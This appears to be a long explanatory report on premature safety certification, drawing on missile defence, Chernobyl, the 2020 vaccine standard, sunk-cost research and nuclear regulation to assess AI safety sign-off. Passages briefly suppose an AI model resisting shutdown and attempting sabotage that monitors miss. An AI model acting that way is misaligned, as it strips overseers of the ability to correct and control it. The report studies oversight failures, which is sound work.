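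The Missile Defense Agency then went two years without attempting another intercept. In April 2004, Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, warned that the system would be "largely unproven" when it went on alert. The agency put the first interceptor in a silo in Alaska that July. The first two attempts with the deployed model came in December 2004 and February 2005, and neither interceptor left the ground. A software fault stopped one, and a faulty support arm in the silo stopped the other. The deployed model first hit a target in September 2006, and by July 2013 it had hit three in eight attempts.

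This is hard to call premature certification, because the agency had no fixed standard to meet. In January 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had freed it from the usual duty to specify in advance what a weapon must be able to do. It would field what it had and improve it later. In its February 2003 budget request, the administration sought an exemption from the law requiring realistic tests before full production, but Congress did not grant it. The Pentagon's test office could criticise the decision but not block it. Officials met the deadline for putting interceptors in the ground, but they left open what the interceptors could do and did not formally declare the system operational in 2004, despite the target date.

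In March 2003 Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told senators that the missile defense system's projected effectiveness against a North Korean missile was in the 90% range. One way to reach that figure is to assume that several interceptors are fired at each warhead. If each interceptor hits five times in eight, three of them will all miss only about 5% of the time. But that calculation assumes the failures are independent, and a software fault shared by every interceptor could stop all three from launching. Only tests of the deployed model could have found such a fault, and the schedule put those tests after deployment.

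There was a reasonable case for hurrying, since North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998 and was reviving its nuclear programme. A poor defence may be better than none, and an interceptor that stays in its silo hurts nobody directly. But a president who thinks the defence works may take more risks in a crisis. In August 2004, less than three months before an election, Bush said that the country would be able to tell tyrants, "You fire, we're going to shoot it down."

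### The unfinished test at Chernobyl

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. If the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine lost its outside electricity, its diesel generators would need about a minute to reach full power. The designers proposed covering part of that gap with the turbines, which would keep spinning for a while and could power the cooling pumps. Engineers tried this on Unit 3 in 1982, but the voltage fell too quickly.

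Chernobyl's Unit 4 started up in December 1983 without a successful test. In *The Legacy of Chernobyl* (1990), Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, reports that the plant's director, Viktor Brukhanov, signed the acceptance papers on 31 December, in time for the unit to count towards that year's plan. Medvedev was not there, and his account of the signature is hard to check, but it fits the chronology. Engineers tried the test again in 1984 and 1985 and failed both times, so it was certainly unfinished when the unit began supplying electricity. If the plant's rules required a successful test first, Brukhanov's signature was premature in this report's sense.

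The fourth attempt at the test led to the disaster of 26 April 1986. The operators wanted to run the test as Unit 4 shut down for maintenance, because otherwise they would have to wait about a year. The grid controller in Kyiv delayed the shutdown for about nine hours, which left the test to a night shift that had not expected to run it. The reactor's power then fell far below the planned level. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to keep the reactor running and went ahead with the test anyway. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

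The early signature was only one cause of the accident. INSAG-7, the International Atomic Energy Agency's revised report of 1992, put much of the blame on the reactor's design. In some conditions, inserting the control rods briefly raised the power instead of lowering it. Tests at another Soviet plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had revealed this in 1983. The chief designer promised changes but did not make them in time, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Soviet officials had thus put off both the design changes and the work left unfinished at the early signature. In April 1986, an attempt to finish that work created the conditions in which the design flaw was fatal.

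Delay also made the turbine test more dangerous. A new reactor of this type is more stable because it holds fresh fuel and extra neutron-absorbing material. By 1986 much of the fuel in Unit 4 was heavily used, and the reactor had become more prone to a runaway rise in power. Delaying a safety test could create a similar problem in an AI project. Testing whether staff can shut a model down is fairly easy before it has any duties. A year later, when the model helps run the project's network, the same test might disrupt work that everyone depends on, and a model that resisted shutdown could do far more damage.

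### The Covid vaccine and the 2020 election

In the autumn of 2020 President Trump was saying that the United States might have a Covid vaccine before the election on 3 November. The FDA planned to require companies seeking emergency authorisation to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. Its scientists chose this period because serious side effects of vaccines usually begin within six weeks. The requirement also meant that no company could realistically qualify before the election.

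The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the requirement anyway, in briefing papers for a public meeting of its vaccine advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called the requirement "just another political hit job". Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied on 20 November, once it had the required safety data. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December. According to press reports, the president's chief of staff told the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, that day to authorise it by the evening or resign. Hahn disputed the account. By then the evidence was complete, so the threat could have changed the timing by only a few hours.

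Several things helped the requirement hold. The FDA had told the companies about it before anyone knew the results, so nobody could say it was aimed at a particular vaccine. Once the advisers had the papers, the requirement could only have been removed in public. Nine drug companies had also promised in September not to apply until large trials showed that their vaccines were safe and effective. They had good reason to keep that promise. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans willing to take a vaccine had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September, and few people might have taken one that looked political. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine office, had said he would resign if the agency approved a vaccine that had not been shown to work.

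A single AI project would lack some of the support the FDA had. The drug companies were separate from the government and could have declined to apply early even if the FDA had given in. Public trust mattered because millions of people had to choose to be vaccinated, whereas a state can use an AI model on a secret network without persuading the public.

The FDA was less firm on 23 August that year, when it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients as a Covid treatment. The day before, Trump had accused people at the agency of delaying treatments until after the election. Hahn greatly overstated the benefit at the announcement and soon apologised. He led the agency under Trump for both the plasma and vaccine decisions, but the FDA had not published a comparable standard for plasma in advance. This fits Henry and Ottaviani's finding that an evaluator benefits from committing to a standard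 before the research begins. But a vaccine for healthy people also called for more caution than a treatment for patients in hospital, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the published standard.

Two months of data also left some questions open. About 19,000 people had received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial, and roughly 9,500 of them had been followed for two months. If none of those 9,500 had a particular side effect, the trial could rule out only rates above about one in 3,000. Doctors identified rare heart inflammation in young men after millions of people had been vaccinated. The FDA had decided how much uncertainty to accept and announced that standard beforehand.

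### Who has to prove what

A political deadline tends to shift the burden of proof from the team that wants to proceed to the testers, because going ahead becomes the plan and people have to justify any delay. Suppose an AI project's limit for the chance of a dangerous flaw is 0.2%, and the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.05% to 1%. With the same evidence and limit, the project waits if the team has to show that the chance is below the limit, but goes ahead if the testers have to show that it is above.

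Carpenter and colleagues observe that everyone can see when the FDA misses a deadline, whereas the damage from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. A tester who asks for another month to check an AI model is at a similar disadvantage, because the delay is certain and she may find nothing. If she finds nothing, her colleagues may decide that she wasted their time and be less patient with her next request.

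Shorter tests weaken her position further, because she is less likely to find the evidence that would justify asking for more testing. A flaw that shows up on average once in a thousand runs has a 5% chance of going unnoticed in three thousand runs, but a 37% chance if the deadline leaves time for only a thousand.

The missile-defence programme did not even have a fixed requirement, so critics could not prove that it had failed to meet one. In the vaccine case, the burden of proof stayed with the companies. A company with six weeks of follow-up data did not yet qualify, and the FDA did not have to predict what data from the remaining weeks would show.

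### When a deadline helps

Slow decisions also do harm. KFF Health News reports that the average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees had paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines don't explain the whole drop, but sick people got useful drugs more than a year sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits may have exceeded the harm.

Deadlines can also speed up safety measures. An agency may take years to write a rule that its industry dislikes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, Congress can set a firm date for such a rule and add penalties for missing it. People affected by the delay can then sue, but courts will dismiss the case if Congress left the decision to act to the agency's discretion. An AI project's safety office could benefit from a similar deadline, such as a date for publishing its test standard for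 the next model.

A deadline is most useful when the person who must sign an approval has stopped learning from tests and is delaying for fear of blame. The deadline should then require a decision, with refusal as acceptable as approval. On paper, the FDA's deadlines work this way, since a rejection also meets the deadline. President Bush's 2002 order on missile defense did not, because the only way to obey it was to deploy the system.

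Even a neutral deadline can favour approval if everyone is waiting for good news. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a regulator could spread its approvals more evenly over the year, or put some approvals from busy periods in a "holding tank" and review them again before they take effect. They add that a regulator that is too strict in general should relax its standard for every drug, not just for those that happen to reach a decision in December.

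## Do sunk costs push large state projects past warnings?

Money already spent can also make people reluctant to stop a project. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. Researchers have often studied whether sunk costs make people keep paying, but much less often whether they make people declare something safe.

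### When it makes sense to finish

Suppose a government has spent $9 billion on a dam and then learns that the finished dam will be worth only $2 billion. If finishing costs another $1 billion, the government should finish, because the dam will be worth more than the remaining cost. If finishing costs $3 billion, it should stop. The $9 billion is spent either way and shouldn't affect the choice.

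Northcraft (1986) argues that in projects with large up-front costs, a small final payment often brings a large return, even if the project never earns back its total cost. Continuing such a project may therefore be sensible. However, the people who estimate the remaining cost and benefit often want to continue, so their figures need checking.

### What happens when people choose a failing investment

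*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports an experiment in which 240 business students played a financial officer at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would receive $10 million, while others learned that a previous officer had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Those who had chosen a division that did badly gave it the most, about $13 million on average. Staw argued that people invest more to justify their earlier decision.

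Later attempts to repeat this have gone less well. In Economics and Business Review (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers report that 365 Polish speakers gave more money to whichever division was doing better, and that it made no difference who had chosen it. They had left out a step in which Staw asked people to justify their first choice, which might matter. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, followed the original procedure more closely with 400 people online. On average, these participants gave the division that had received the first investment the following amounts:

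| Result of the first investment | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Bad | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves. But after bad results they gave it less than half the money, so they were withdrawing, only more slowly than people who had inherited the choice. The gap between the two groups was also larger after good results ($2.5 million) than after bad ones ($1.4 million), which is hard to explain as an attempt to justify a mistake. People who picked a division may have thought it was the better one from the start.

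### What happens when a project is nearly finished

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The company had spent 90% of its $10 million budget when a competitor began selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish. In another version, the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed using $1 million to develop such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

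Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which they sold theatre season tickets at either full price or a discount, chosen at random. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 for those who had paid less. The difference was not significant in the second half of the season, so the effect seems to have worn off.

In the plane example, the company that had spent more was also closer to finishing. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and progress separately in 1993 and found that being close to completion made people continue, while the amount spent did not. People may want to finish what they have started, or may reasonably think that a nearly finished plane is more likely to work.

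### What the research shows overall

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined more than 35 years of research to compare explanations for escalation. On average, sunk costs and personal responsibility were both associated with more escalation. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, which covers 20 experiments, found a large sunk cost effect that was stronger in IT projects.

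These averages may be too high, because some of the samples were small. Olivola (2018) put at least 150 people in each group of his sunk-cost experiments, which he notes was several times more than in earlier studies such as Arkes and Blumer's. A study with 30 people in each of two groups can reach statistical significance only if the groups differ by about half a standard deviation or more. If journals mostly publish significant results, small studies that happen to overestimate the effect are more likely to appear. Some null results were published, though, such as *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), which found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons of marketing decisions.

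Marius Guenzel's research on company takeovers, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions*, is probably better evidence than the role-playing studies because the companies were spending real money. In some takeovers the buyer promises a fixed number of its own shares, so the dollar price depends on how the share price moves before the deal closes. Two buyers can therefore make similar deals but pay different amounts, partly by luck. Guenzel studied 558 observations from 1980 to 2016 and found that these price differences affected whether firms later sold what they had bought, although under standard economic theory they shouldn't.

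### Why governments find it hard to stop

A government can tax and borrow, so it can keep funding a failing project for much longer than a company, which eventually runs out of cash or loses its lenders. Contractors on large public projects also tend to spread the work over many electoral districts, so a legislator who votes to cancel a project may be voting to cut jobs in their own district.

Cancellation also looks like an admission of waste. In 1981, during a debate on a canal between the Tennessee and Tombigbee rivers, Senator Jeremiah Denton said that ending a project after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Denton represented Alabama, which stood to gain from the canal, so he may not have believed the argument, but Arkes and Blumer point out that he apparently expected it to persuade people. More recently, *Revisiting the Psychology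 of Waste* replicated two of three earlier studies in which people made worse choices to avoid waste.

Persistence can also bring political benefits. In experiments reported in *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), observers entrusted 29% more money to people who had stuck with a failing course than to people who had not. A minister who wants the public's trust may therefore have a rational reason to continue a project because of its sunk costs, even if the public would be better off without it.

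The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *sunk cost* that many supposed sunk-cost fallacies are not fallacies, and that when organisations persist, the cause is probably not psychological. The case of Concorde, the supersonic airliner that gave the "Concorde fallacy" its name, partly supports him. Britain and France kept paying for it after its commercial prospects had collapsed, but their 1962 treaty had no cancellation clause. When a new British government wanted to withdraw in 1964, it feared that France would sue. The treaty had made withdrawal expensive, and ministers were right to consider that future cost.

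### The Nunn-McCurdy law

The United States has a law that forces the Pentagon to reconsider weapons programmes whose costs have grown too much. Congress made it permanent in 1982, and it takes its name from Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy. A "critical" breach occurs when a programme's cost per unit rises at least 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one. Since 2009, the programme must then end unless the defence secretary certifies that:

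- it is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would do the job acceptably;
- the Pentagon's independent cost office considers the new estimate reasonable;
- it matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further costs.

Money already spent is not on the list, so the secretary can't formally justify a programme by what it has cost so far. But past spending can still affect the comparison with alternatives. If a missile needs another $20 billion and a replacement would cost $30 billion, the missile is cheaper to finish, whatever it has already cost. The same missile might have lost that comparison five years earlier, when it still needed $40 billion. A manager who expects bad news therefore benefits if it comes out late, when most of the money has been spent.

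Programmes have also avoided breaches by changing the baseline. The Pentagon used to reset a programme's baseline after costs rose, which made later growth look smaller. Congress responded in the 2006 defence act by requiring programmes to compare their costs with the original baseline as well.

### Sentinel

Sentinel is the US Air Force's planned replacement for its Minuteman III nuclear missiles. Northrop Grumman won the main development contract in 2020 as the only bidder, after Boeing withdrew, so the programme had no commercial competitor. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost per missile had risen by at least 37%, enough to count as a critical breach. By July the estimated total had reached about $141 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate. Much of the increase came from silos, launch centres and communications rather than the missile itself.

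William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, certified the programme that month, concluding that it was essential and that no cheaper alternative would meet the military's needs. But he also withdrew its approval for full development and ordered a restructuring, which he expected to delay the programme by several years. In 2025 the Air Force decided that it would mostly have to dig new silos instead of reusing old ones. In February 2026 it said it aimed to finish the restructuring by the end of the year and have the first missiles ready in the early 2030s, rather than by the original target of 2029.

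LaPlante's decision isn't clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Officials who believe the country needs land-based missiles would probably have approved Sentinel at the higher price even if they had spent nothing on it. Critics who think submarines and bombers are enough would have cancelled it even at its original price.

The Pentagon rarely refuses to certify a programme after a critical breach, though it ended a Navy missile-defence programme in 2001 and an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008. The Government Accountability Office counted 74 breaches by 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009, including less serious ones that don't require certification. This record doesn't show how many certifications were mistakes, because the worst programmes may end before they reach the threshold. But the person who decides also runs the department that wanted the weapon, and nobody independent has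 to agree that it is essential.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after spending about $2 billion. Workers had dug roughly 23 kilometres of an 87-kilometre tunnel. The estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion, and most of the foreign contributions that supporters had promised had not arrived. President Clinton urged Congress to continue, warning that abandoning the collider would signal that America was giving up its leadership in basic science, but Congress provided $640 million to shut it down.

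The sunk cost was large, but the remaining cost was more than four times as large. By the rule from the dam example, the collider was worth finishing only if its results were worth at least $9 billion. It was also far from completion, so this fits Conlon and Garland's finding that people mainly want to finish projects that are nearly done.

Politics mattered too. Many states supported the collider while they hoped to host it, and some of that support disappeared once the government chose Texas. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 280 to 150 against the collider, a day after saving NASA's space station by a single vote. The station had already cost several times as much as the collider, but it also provided work in more states and had a stronger foreign-policy case, so we can't tell from the votes which of these saved it.

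Both the collider and Sentinel had strong backers in the executive branch. They differed mainly in who could stop them. Legislators voted on the collider every year and had other uses for the money. Only a few legislators might know enough about a secret AI project to ask what another year of funding would buy.

### From spending money to declaring a model safe

None of these cases shows anyone calling something dangerous safe because of the money already spent on it. A senator who funds a canal for bad reasons can still be honest about the chance that its banks will fail. Sunk costs can cause premature certification only if they change how people judge the risk or make them sign off despite what they believe.

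A very costly training run could create that link because the money is spent before the model is tested. After a $10 billion run, a single project would need comparatively little money to put the model to use, so it would have almost no financial reason to stop. The radar-proof plane also needed little more money, whereas the collider still needed most of its funding. The main reason left for rejecting the model is its risk, which the signer has to estimate from incomplete evidence. She can't cite the low cost of finishing as a reason to approve a model that breaks the safety rule, so if she is reluctant to write off the $10 billion, she can approve the model only by finding that the risk is lower.

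Some of her reluctance may be reasonable, because the project may need to train another model if this one fails. If lessons from the first run cut the cost of the second to $4 billion, rejecting the model would mean spending $4 billion and accepting a delay, and leaders can weigh both against the danger. They would be wrong to count the original $10 billion, and neither figure should change the estimated risk.

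Arkes and Blumer offer some evidence that spending can change such estimates. In another version of the plane experiment, they asked students how likely the plane was to succeed financially. The average answer was 41% when the company had already spent $9 million and 34% when it had spent nothing. The researchers could not tell whether optimism made people continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing. Some of the optimism may also have been reasonable, since a nearly finished plane has fewer technical problems left to solve.

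The students who had "spent" the money put the odds that the plane would sell well about 1.35 times as high as the other students did. If a signer underestimated the odds of a dangerous flaw in an AI model by the same factor, a 0.25% chance would be judged as 0.19%, just under the 0.2% limit used in the second section. A 1% chance would be judged as 0.74% and still fail. But a safety case may combine several judgments, such as whether the model would attempt sabotage and whether monitors would miss it. If an estimate multiplied five small probabilities and each shrank by that factor, the result would fall by a factor of about 4.5, and a 0.8% risk would pass. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the bias in students' guesses about a plane's sales affects engineers' judgments about safety to the same degree.

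*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined real risk assessments at a bank that tried to limit lenders' escalating commitment to troubled borrowers by monitoring the lenders more closely or giving the loan to someone else. Both measures reduced escalation, but some lenders avoided them by resisting a downgrade of the borrower's risk rating, and then became more committed to those borrowers. An AI project could have the same problem if a "high risk" rating automatically brought in a review board, because the team would have a reason to choose a lower rating even if nobody had asked it to.

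### Nuclear plants that never opened

US regulators used to wait until a nuclear plant was mostly built before deciding whether it could operate. Arkes and Blumer quote an industry executive who wanted companies to start building before opponents could challenge the licence, because with enough steel and concrete in the ground "no one in their right mind will stop us".

He was wrong about at least two plants. In November 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission halted safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of poor quality control. Its owners said it was 97% complete, but they abandoned nuclear power there and converted it to burn coal. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service, mainly because state and county officials refused to support an evacuation plan. These cases show that a very large sunk cost need not decide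 a safety question, at least when the people who can say no didn't spend the money. Many other disputed plants did open, so we can't tell from these two how often an expensive plant gets an undeserved licence.

### Changing who decides, or when

Sunk costs might still influence a new signer. When Arkes and Blumer described the plane company in the third person, 64% of students still wanted it to spend the last $1 million, compared with 85% of those who imagined running it. In a study of a working organisation, Dunegan found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the next one. In eight experiments with 6,076 participants, Olivola found that other people's sunk costs also influence decisions. In one, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had spent time and money on it.

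Teaching signers about sunk costs may not help much either. Arkes and Blumer gave a ski-trip problem to economics students who had just studied sunk costs, and about a third of them chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more. The share was about the same among psychology students who had never taken economics.

It may be easier to change when the tests happen. If a project tests a model during training, it has less to write off when a test fails. The first section described companies that planned to test each time effective compute grew by a factor of two, four or six. If all the growth came from adding computation to a single run, then by the next test 50%, 75% or 83% of the run's computation so far would have been spent since the last one. A failure would put less money at stake under the shortest interval, especially if the project could go back to the last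 version that passed. Early tests can't replace the final ones, though, because a dangerous ability may appear only near the end of training, after most of the money has been spent.

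## How do mission identity and leaders' reputations bend safety judgments?

Mission identity and reputation can make it hard to call a project's result unsafe, even for someone who has spent none of the project's money. Mission identity means that members see the project's success as part of who they are, so a safety objection feels disloyal. A leader who has publicly backed a design also loses standing if she later admits she was wrong.

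Identifying with the mission can change how risky a leader believes a model is, whereas concern for her reputation can lead her to sign off on the model as safe without changing that belief. For example, a director who identifies with the project might see a worrying test result and sincerely conclude that the risk is 0.1%, while one who is protecting her reputation might privately put it at 2% and sign off anyway.

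### Taking the project's side

In *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2005), workers such as army officers trained at West Point have an ideal of how a member of their organisation should behave, and feel worse about themselves when they fall short of it. Akerlof and Kranton argue that this kind of motivation is most useful when an employer can't easily observe or reward effort. Effort is often hard to observe in safety testing, because a clean result looks the same whether or not the tester searched hard.

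The effect of mission identity on safety depends on the project's ideal of a good member. If the ideal is someone who gets models out before the foreign rival does, a tester who asks for another month falls short. The person who signs off early would fall short instead if the ideal were someone who finds the flaw that everyone else missed.

Taking a side can also change how people read evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in 1995 by giving participants the same file from a lawsuit over a road accident and asking them to predict the judge's award. When participants knew their side before reading the file, those arguing for the plaintiff predicted an award about $18,500 higher on average than those arguing for the defendant. When they learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000. A tester who joins an AI project likewise knows which side she is on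 before she sees any results.

The evidence on professional identity is weaker. The encyclopedia entry *identity economics* mentions an experiment in which bankers behaved more dishonestly after researchers reminded them of their profession. A larger 2019 study of bankers in other countries did not reproduce the result.

### A regulator with a mission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Its great ambition was to develop the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes. In the early 1970s the AEC's dual role as promoter and regulator led to a bitter dispute about emergency cooling in ordinary reactors.

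If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the core could melt even after the reactor had shut down, unless an emergency system flooded it within about a minute. By 1966 experts had realised that a melted core in the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building, so public safety depended heavily on emergency systems that nobody had tested in a realistic accident.

The AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety asked for more research, but the AEC spent less. J. Samuel Walker's history *Containing the Atom*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reprinted, records that annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million from 1968 to 1971. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, had a tight budget and moved money to breeder safety with the commissioners' support.

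In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho drained the water from a small, electrically heated model of a reactor and turned on the emergency cooling water. Steam pressure kept it away from the core, and about 90% flowed out through the break that had drained the model. The model was crude. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop where commercial plants had two to four, which made it easier for the water to escape. But the computer programs used to assess emergency cooling had not predicted the failure, and the AEC relied on such programs to license real plants.

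Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee also found that the metal casing around overheated fuel could swell by more than 100%, which might block the flow of water. Industry tests had suggested a limit of 60%. The casing could turn brittle well below the 2,700°F that manufacturers considered safe.

The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results secret, at first even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The agency asked a task force to review the problem, but in June 1971, before the task force had finished, the commissioners issued interim rules that included a temperature limit of 2,300°F. Walker concludes that they hurried "primarily for political reasons". Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays, more than 50 plant applications were under review, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor.

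The AEC was supposed to have "reasonable assurance" that emergency cooling would work. Most of the task force thought existing designs were cautious enough. But on 1 June two AEC specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned that nobody could predict the system's performance well enough "to provide a clear basis for licensing". If they were right, the rules led to premature certification.

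### What the laboratory scientists said

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publicised the failed tests, and in January 1972 the AEC opened national hearings. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the critics and written soon afterwards, quotes much of the testimony.

Colmar called the interim rules "a triumph of hope over reason". Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, testified that changing one variable by 20% could turn an acceptable cooling system into one that failed to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said the measurements were uncertain by at least that much. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed with Lauben but admitted that Lauben understood the subject better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, read out the names of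 28 colleagues who shared his doubts.

Some of these people suffered professionally for their views. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had made his team remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. He later lost his position, although officials denied this was a reprisal. An AEC lawyer also accidentally gave the critics a list of tips for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

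In autumn 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the AEC told its local licensing boards to ignore the cooling question and proceed with 17 new plants. The final rules, issued in December 1973, were only slightly stricter than the interim ones. By then a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken safety research for ordinary reactors away from Shaw, who resigned.

In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. According to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975. The cooling dispute was only one cause of the AEC's abolition. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the hearings made the AEC look like a zealous promoter, but that it had already lost a major environmental lawsuit and the White House already wanted to merge it into a larger energy agency.

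### How much of this was mission identity?

Leaders who believed in nuclear power seem to have taken the bad news lightly. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman until August 1971, told Nixon that the chance of an accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate". Shaw thought people had "taken a little bit of data and made a big thing out of it".

Personal reputation can't easily explain everything that followed. James Schlesinger, an economist, succeeded Seaborg after the interim rules came out, so he had no earlier judgment about them to protect. He encouraged the Oak Ridge scientists to testify freely and was upset to learn how weak the evidence was. But he also defended Shaw, and he was still chairman when the AEC told the boards to license the 17 plants.

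However, many of the AEC's internal critics had also devoted their careers to nuclear power. They had run the experiments, while the commissioners had to keep plants opening, so the two groups' different jobs may explain their disagreement better than their loyalties do. Nuclear power also faced commercial pressure, since it had to compete with coal and each month's delay cost utilities millions of dollars. We therefore can't tell from the AEC how mission identity would affect safety judgments in a project without commercial pressure.

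The commissioners may also have been right about the cooling systems. In 1978, as Time described, the NRC drained a small test reactor in Idaho to see whether emergency cooling would work. It did, and the fuel stayed cooler than expected. The test reactor was much smaller than a commercial one, but the result suggests that the Idaho model had exaggerated the problem. The result doesn't justify the 1972 licences, because nobody had that evidence when the AEC issued them.

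### A manager who knows she is wrong

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, explain how a rational manager might continue a bad project to protect her reputation. In their model, she chooses between two projects, only one of which suits the circumstances. A talented manager is more likely to know which one at the start. A manager who doesn't know has to guess, and learns the answer partway through. Future employers see whether she switches projects and how the final one turns out, but not what she knew.

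In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 of 200 managers are talented. At the start, 80 of the talented managers and 40 of the others can tell which project is right. The rest guess, and half of them guess wrong, so 10 talented managers and 30 others later find that they chose badly. If all 40 switched projects, an employer would think that a manager who switched had a 25% chance of being talented (10 out of 40), and that one who didn't had a 56% chance (90 out of 160).

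Suppose each percentage point of reputation is worth one unit of future pay, and switching would improve the current project by 20 units. Switching would cost the manager 31 units of future pay, so she continues with the wrong project. Once employers realise that every manager continues, they learn little from seeing her do so and put her chance of being talented at about 50%. Switching would still cost her about 25 units, so nobody switches.

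The problem disappears if employers see the same information as the manager, because they then know that she guessed wrong whether or not she switches. It also shrinks if her reputation is already secure. If employers are 99% sure that she is talented, switching lowers her reputation by only about two points, so she switches. Kanodia and colleagues add that a late switch could look worse than an early one, which would make managers more stubborn as spending rose, even if they ignored sunk costs. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) supports the general idea with experiments in which hidden information played a key role in when people persisted.

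For the director of an AI project, signing off on safety is the equivalent of continuing. If she chose the training method and a private test now reveals a serious flaw, stopping would show the minister that she had not foreseen it. Her temptation to sign might be stronger than the manager's in the model. The manager bears the full loss from continuing, but if an unsafe AI system caused a disaster, most of the harm would fall on other people.

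### The fire at Windscale

Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, had two reactors that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. After the government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, staff also used the reactors to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that the weapons programme needed. Ministers were in a hurry because they feared an international ban on nuclear tests might come before the bomb was ready.

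Radiation caused energy to build up in the Windscale reactors' graphite, which could release it suddenly as heat. Staff prevented this by periodically heating the graphite to release the energy under control, and they had done so eight times. During the ninth attempt, in October 1957, they thought the release was dying away and heated the core again. The reactor caught fire. Radioactive iodine escaped, and officials had to dispose of milk from 200 square miles of countryside, according to *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* (Flynn, 2023).

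According to Daxue Sun, an operator told the inquiry that earlier reheatings had caused "no serious ill effects". This was weak evidence of safety, because even eight releases without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 31%, with 95% confidence.

The inquiry's chairman, William Penney, ran the laboratory that designed Britain's nuclear weapons. When an MP asked for an independent committee, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan listed the members of Penney's in reply, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. One member was deputy director of the Atomic Energy Authority's research establishment, and two were engineering consultants to the Authority, which also ran Windscale. The committee still criticized the operation severely, finding that staff had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly, that the instruments were inadequate, and that the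 Authority had not given operators proper written instructions.

The bomb programme's demands help explain why Britain kept such awkward reactors running, but they don't prove that anyone at Windscale skipped a precaution to meet a production target.

### Why Macmillan withheld the report

Macmillan had just returned from Washington, where President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to let the United States share nuclear secrets with Britain again. In his diary Macmillan praised the honesty of Penney's report, but he feared that publishing it would discourage Congress from agreeing. According to Hansard, he told MPs on 8 November that he wanted to give them "the fullest possible information". He published what he called a "less technical version" and said Penney had written the full report to help the Authority manage Windscale.

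Congress changed the law in 1958. Britain kept the full report secret until January 1988. Other papers newly released at that time showed that American officials had known more about the accident than the British public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*. When an MP asked in 1986 when the full report had been published, a minister answered by naming the shorter government papers (Hansard, 1986).

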